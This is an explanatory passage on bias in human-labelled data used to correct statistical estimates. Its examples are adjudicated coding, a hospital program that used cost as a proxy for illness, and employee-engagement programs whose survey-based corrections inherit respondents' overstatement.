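Every correction described here treats the trusted labels as the truth, but human coders make mistakes too. To correct for some of these mistakes, *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) adds a second check, in which adjudicators review some of the first coders' labels, again chosen with known probabilities. This adjusts the estimate to agree with the adjudicators' labels instead of the coders'.

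If the coding instructions count friendly swearing as toxic, the corrected estimate will be too high even if coders and adjudicators agree perfectly. Labels can also accurately record the wrong quantity. The hospital program that used costs to represent illness had accurate labels, and a correction based on more of them would have improved the estimate of average cost, but not of how ill the patients were.

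*The Measurement-Entitlement Gap* (2026) discusses programs that infer how engaged employees are from their emails and other digital records. Supporters present these records as more objective than questionnaires, but developers often train the programs on questionnaire answers. A slow reply might mean that an employee has lost interest, but she might also be ill, concentrating hard or in another time zone. An employer could correct the program's average by giving questionnaires to a random sample of staff. But if employees overstate their engagement by 10 points on average because they fear for their jobs, the corrected average will also be about 10 points too high.
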